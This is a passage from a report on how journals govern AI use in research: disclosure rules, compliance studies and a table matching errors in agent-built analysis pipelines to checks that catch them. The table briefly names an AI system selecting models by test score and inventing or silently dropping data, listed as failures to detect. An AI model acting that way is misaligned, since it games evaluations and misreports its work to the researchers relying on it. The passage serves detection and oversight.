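Most of these checks are voluntary, and publishers' rules mainly concern disclosure. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* requires researchers who use AI in the research itself to describe that use in detail in the methods section. The Association for Computing Machinery requires authors to disclose such use fully, according to *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026). Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026), a comparison of 49 policies for authors, notes that the JAMA Network of medical journals also asks authors to describe AI use in their research under methods.

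The *Science* journals come closest to asking for a record of the work. In March 2026 their editorial policy called for the full prompt, the tool and its version. According to Manusights, the journals' guidelines also require authors to report data analysis by AI, and AI edits that change what code does, with the model's name and version. As stated, none of these rules requires the log of the agent's session. The prompt is only the start of that session, and the sepsis researcher's one-sentence prompt specified almost nothing.

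REFORMS also has no item for prompts or for the analyses that an agent discarded, although it has items for the data, the code, the computing environment and a script that reproduces the results. In its 2014 principles for reproducible research, the US National Institutes of Health called for reporting standards and checklists in journals, but those principles long predate agents that write their own analyses.

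Several teams have measured compliance with disclosure rules. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had AI policies. They also examined the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, and only 76 explicitly disclosed AI use. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) reports that disclosure is increasing from this very low level. He and Bu studied AI help with writing, so their results don't show how many authors hide a pipeline built by AI.

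Computer scientists disclose AI use more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR and 40% of papers at the language-processing conference EMNLP. But 95 of the ICLR submissions contained an identical statement, which included all the expected details but is very unlikely to have described 95 different projects accurately.

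Requiring authors to provide logs on request would probably achieve little. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request, and 93% of those authors did not. Journals would instead have to collect the logs before publication, and hospitals would first have to remove patients' details from them. Some journals already run authors' code. This confirms that the code produces the reported numbers, but it would not detect a wrong target, because the pipeline would still produce the same numbers.

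### Matching errors to checks

The entries below are based more on how each check works than on trials, because most of these checks have not been tested directly on pipelines built by front ends. Nearly all the automated checks miss framing errors, because the program correctly carries out a badly defined task. Catching these errors takes a person who knows the subject and sees the definition in time to change it.

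| Error | Checks that can catch it | Checks it usually passes | Who has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is a poor proxy, such as cost for medical need | Written task definition | Locked test set, shuffled labels, baseline, data from another site | Someone who knows the subject |
| The study predicts an outcome when the question is about the effect of an action | Task definition that states how people will use the answer | Locked test set, shuffled labels, baseline, data from another site | Someone who knows the subject |
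| An input is illegitimate, such as antibiotic orders | Written reason for each input, models trained on one column | Locked test set, shuffled labels, data from another site | Someone who knows the subject and when staff record each item |
| The program chooses features before the split | Locked test set, shuffled labels, code checkers | Task definition | Anyone who can run the check in the right order |
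| One patient is in both the training and test sets | Split by patient, data from another site, second model | Labels shuffled row by row | Someone who knows how the hospital keeps its records |
| The system picks the model with the best test score | Locked test set, registered plan, logs | Baseline, shuffled labels if only the final program runs again | The colleague who holds the test data |
| The system invents data or uses only part of them | Logs, locked test set | Registered plan, review of the paper alone | Someone who reads the logs |
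| The researcher tunes a prompt until the labels fit | Registration for a future model | Rerun of the same prompt on the same model | Anyone who can compare the report with the registered plan |
| The conclusion depends on one defensible choice | Many analyses reported together | Locked test set, code checkers | A statistician, with someone who knows which choices make sense |
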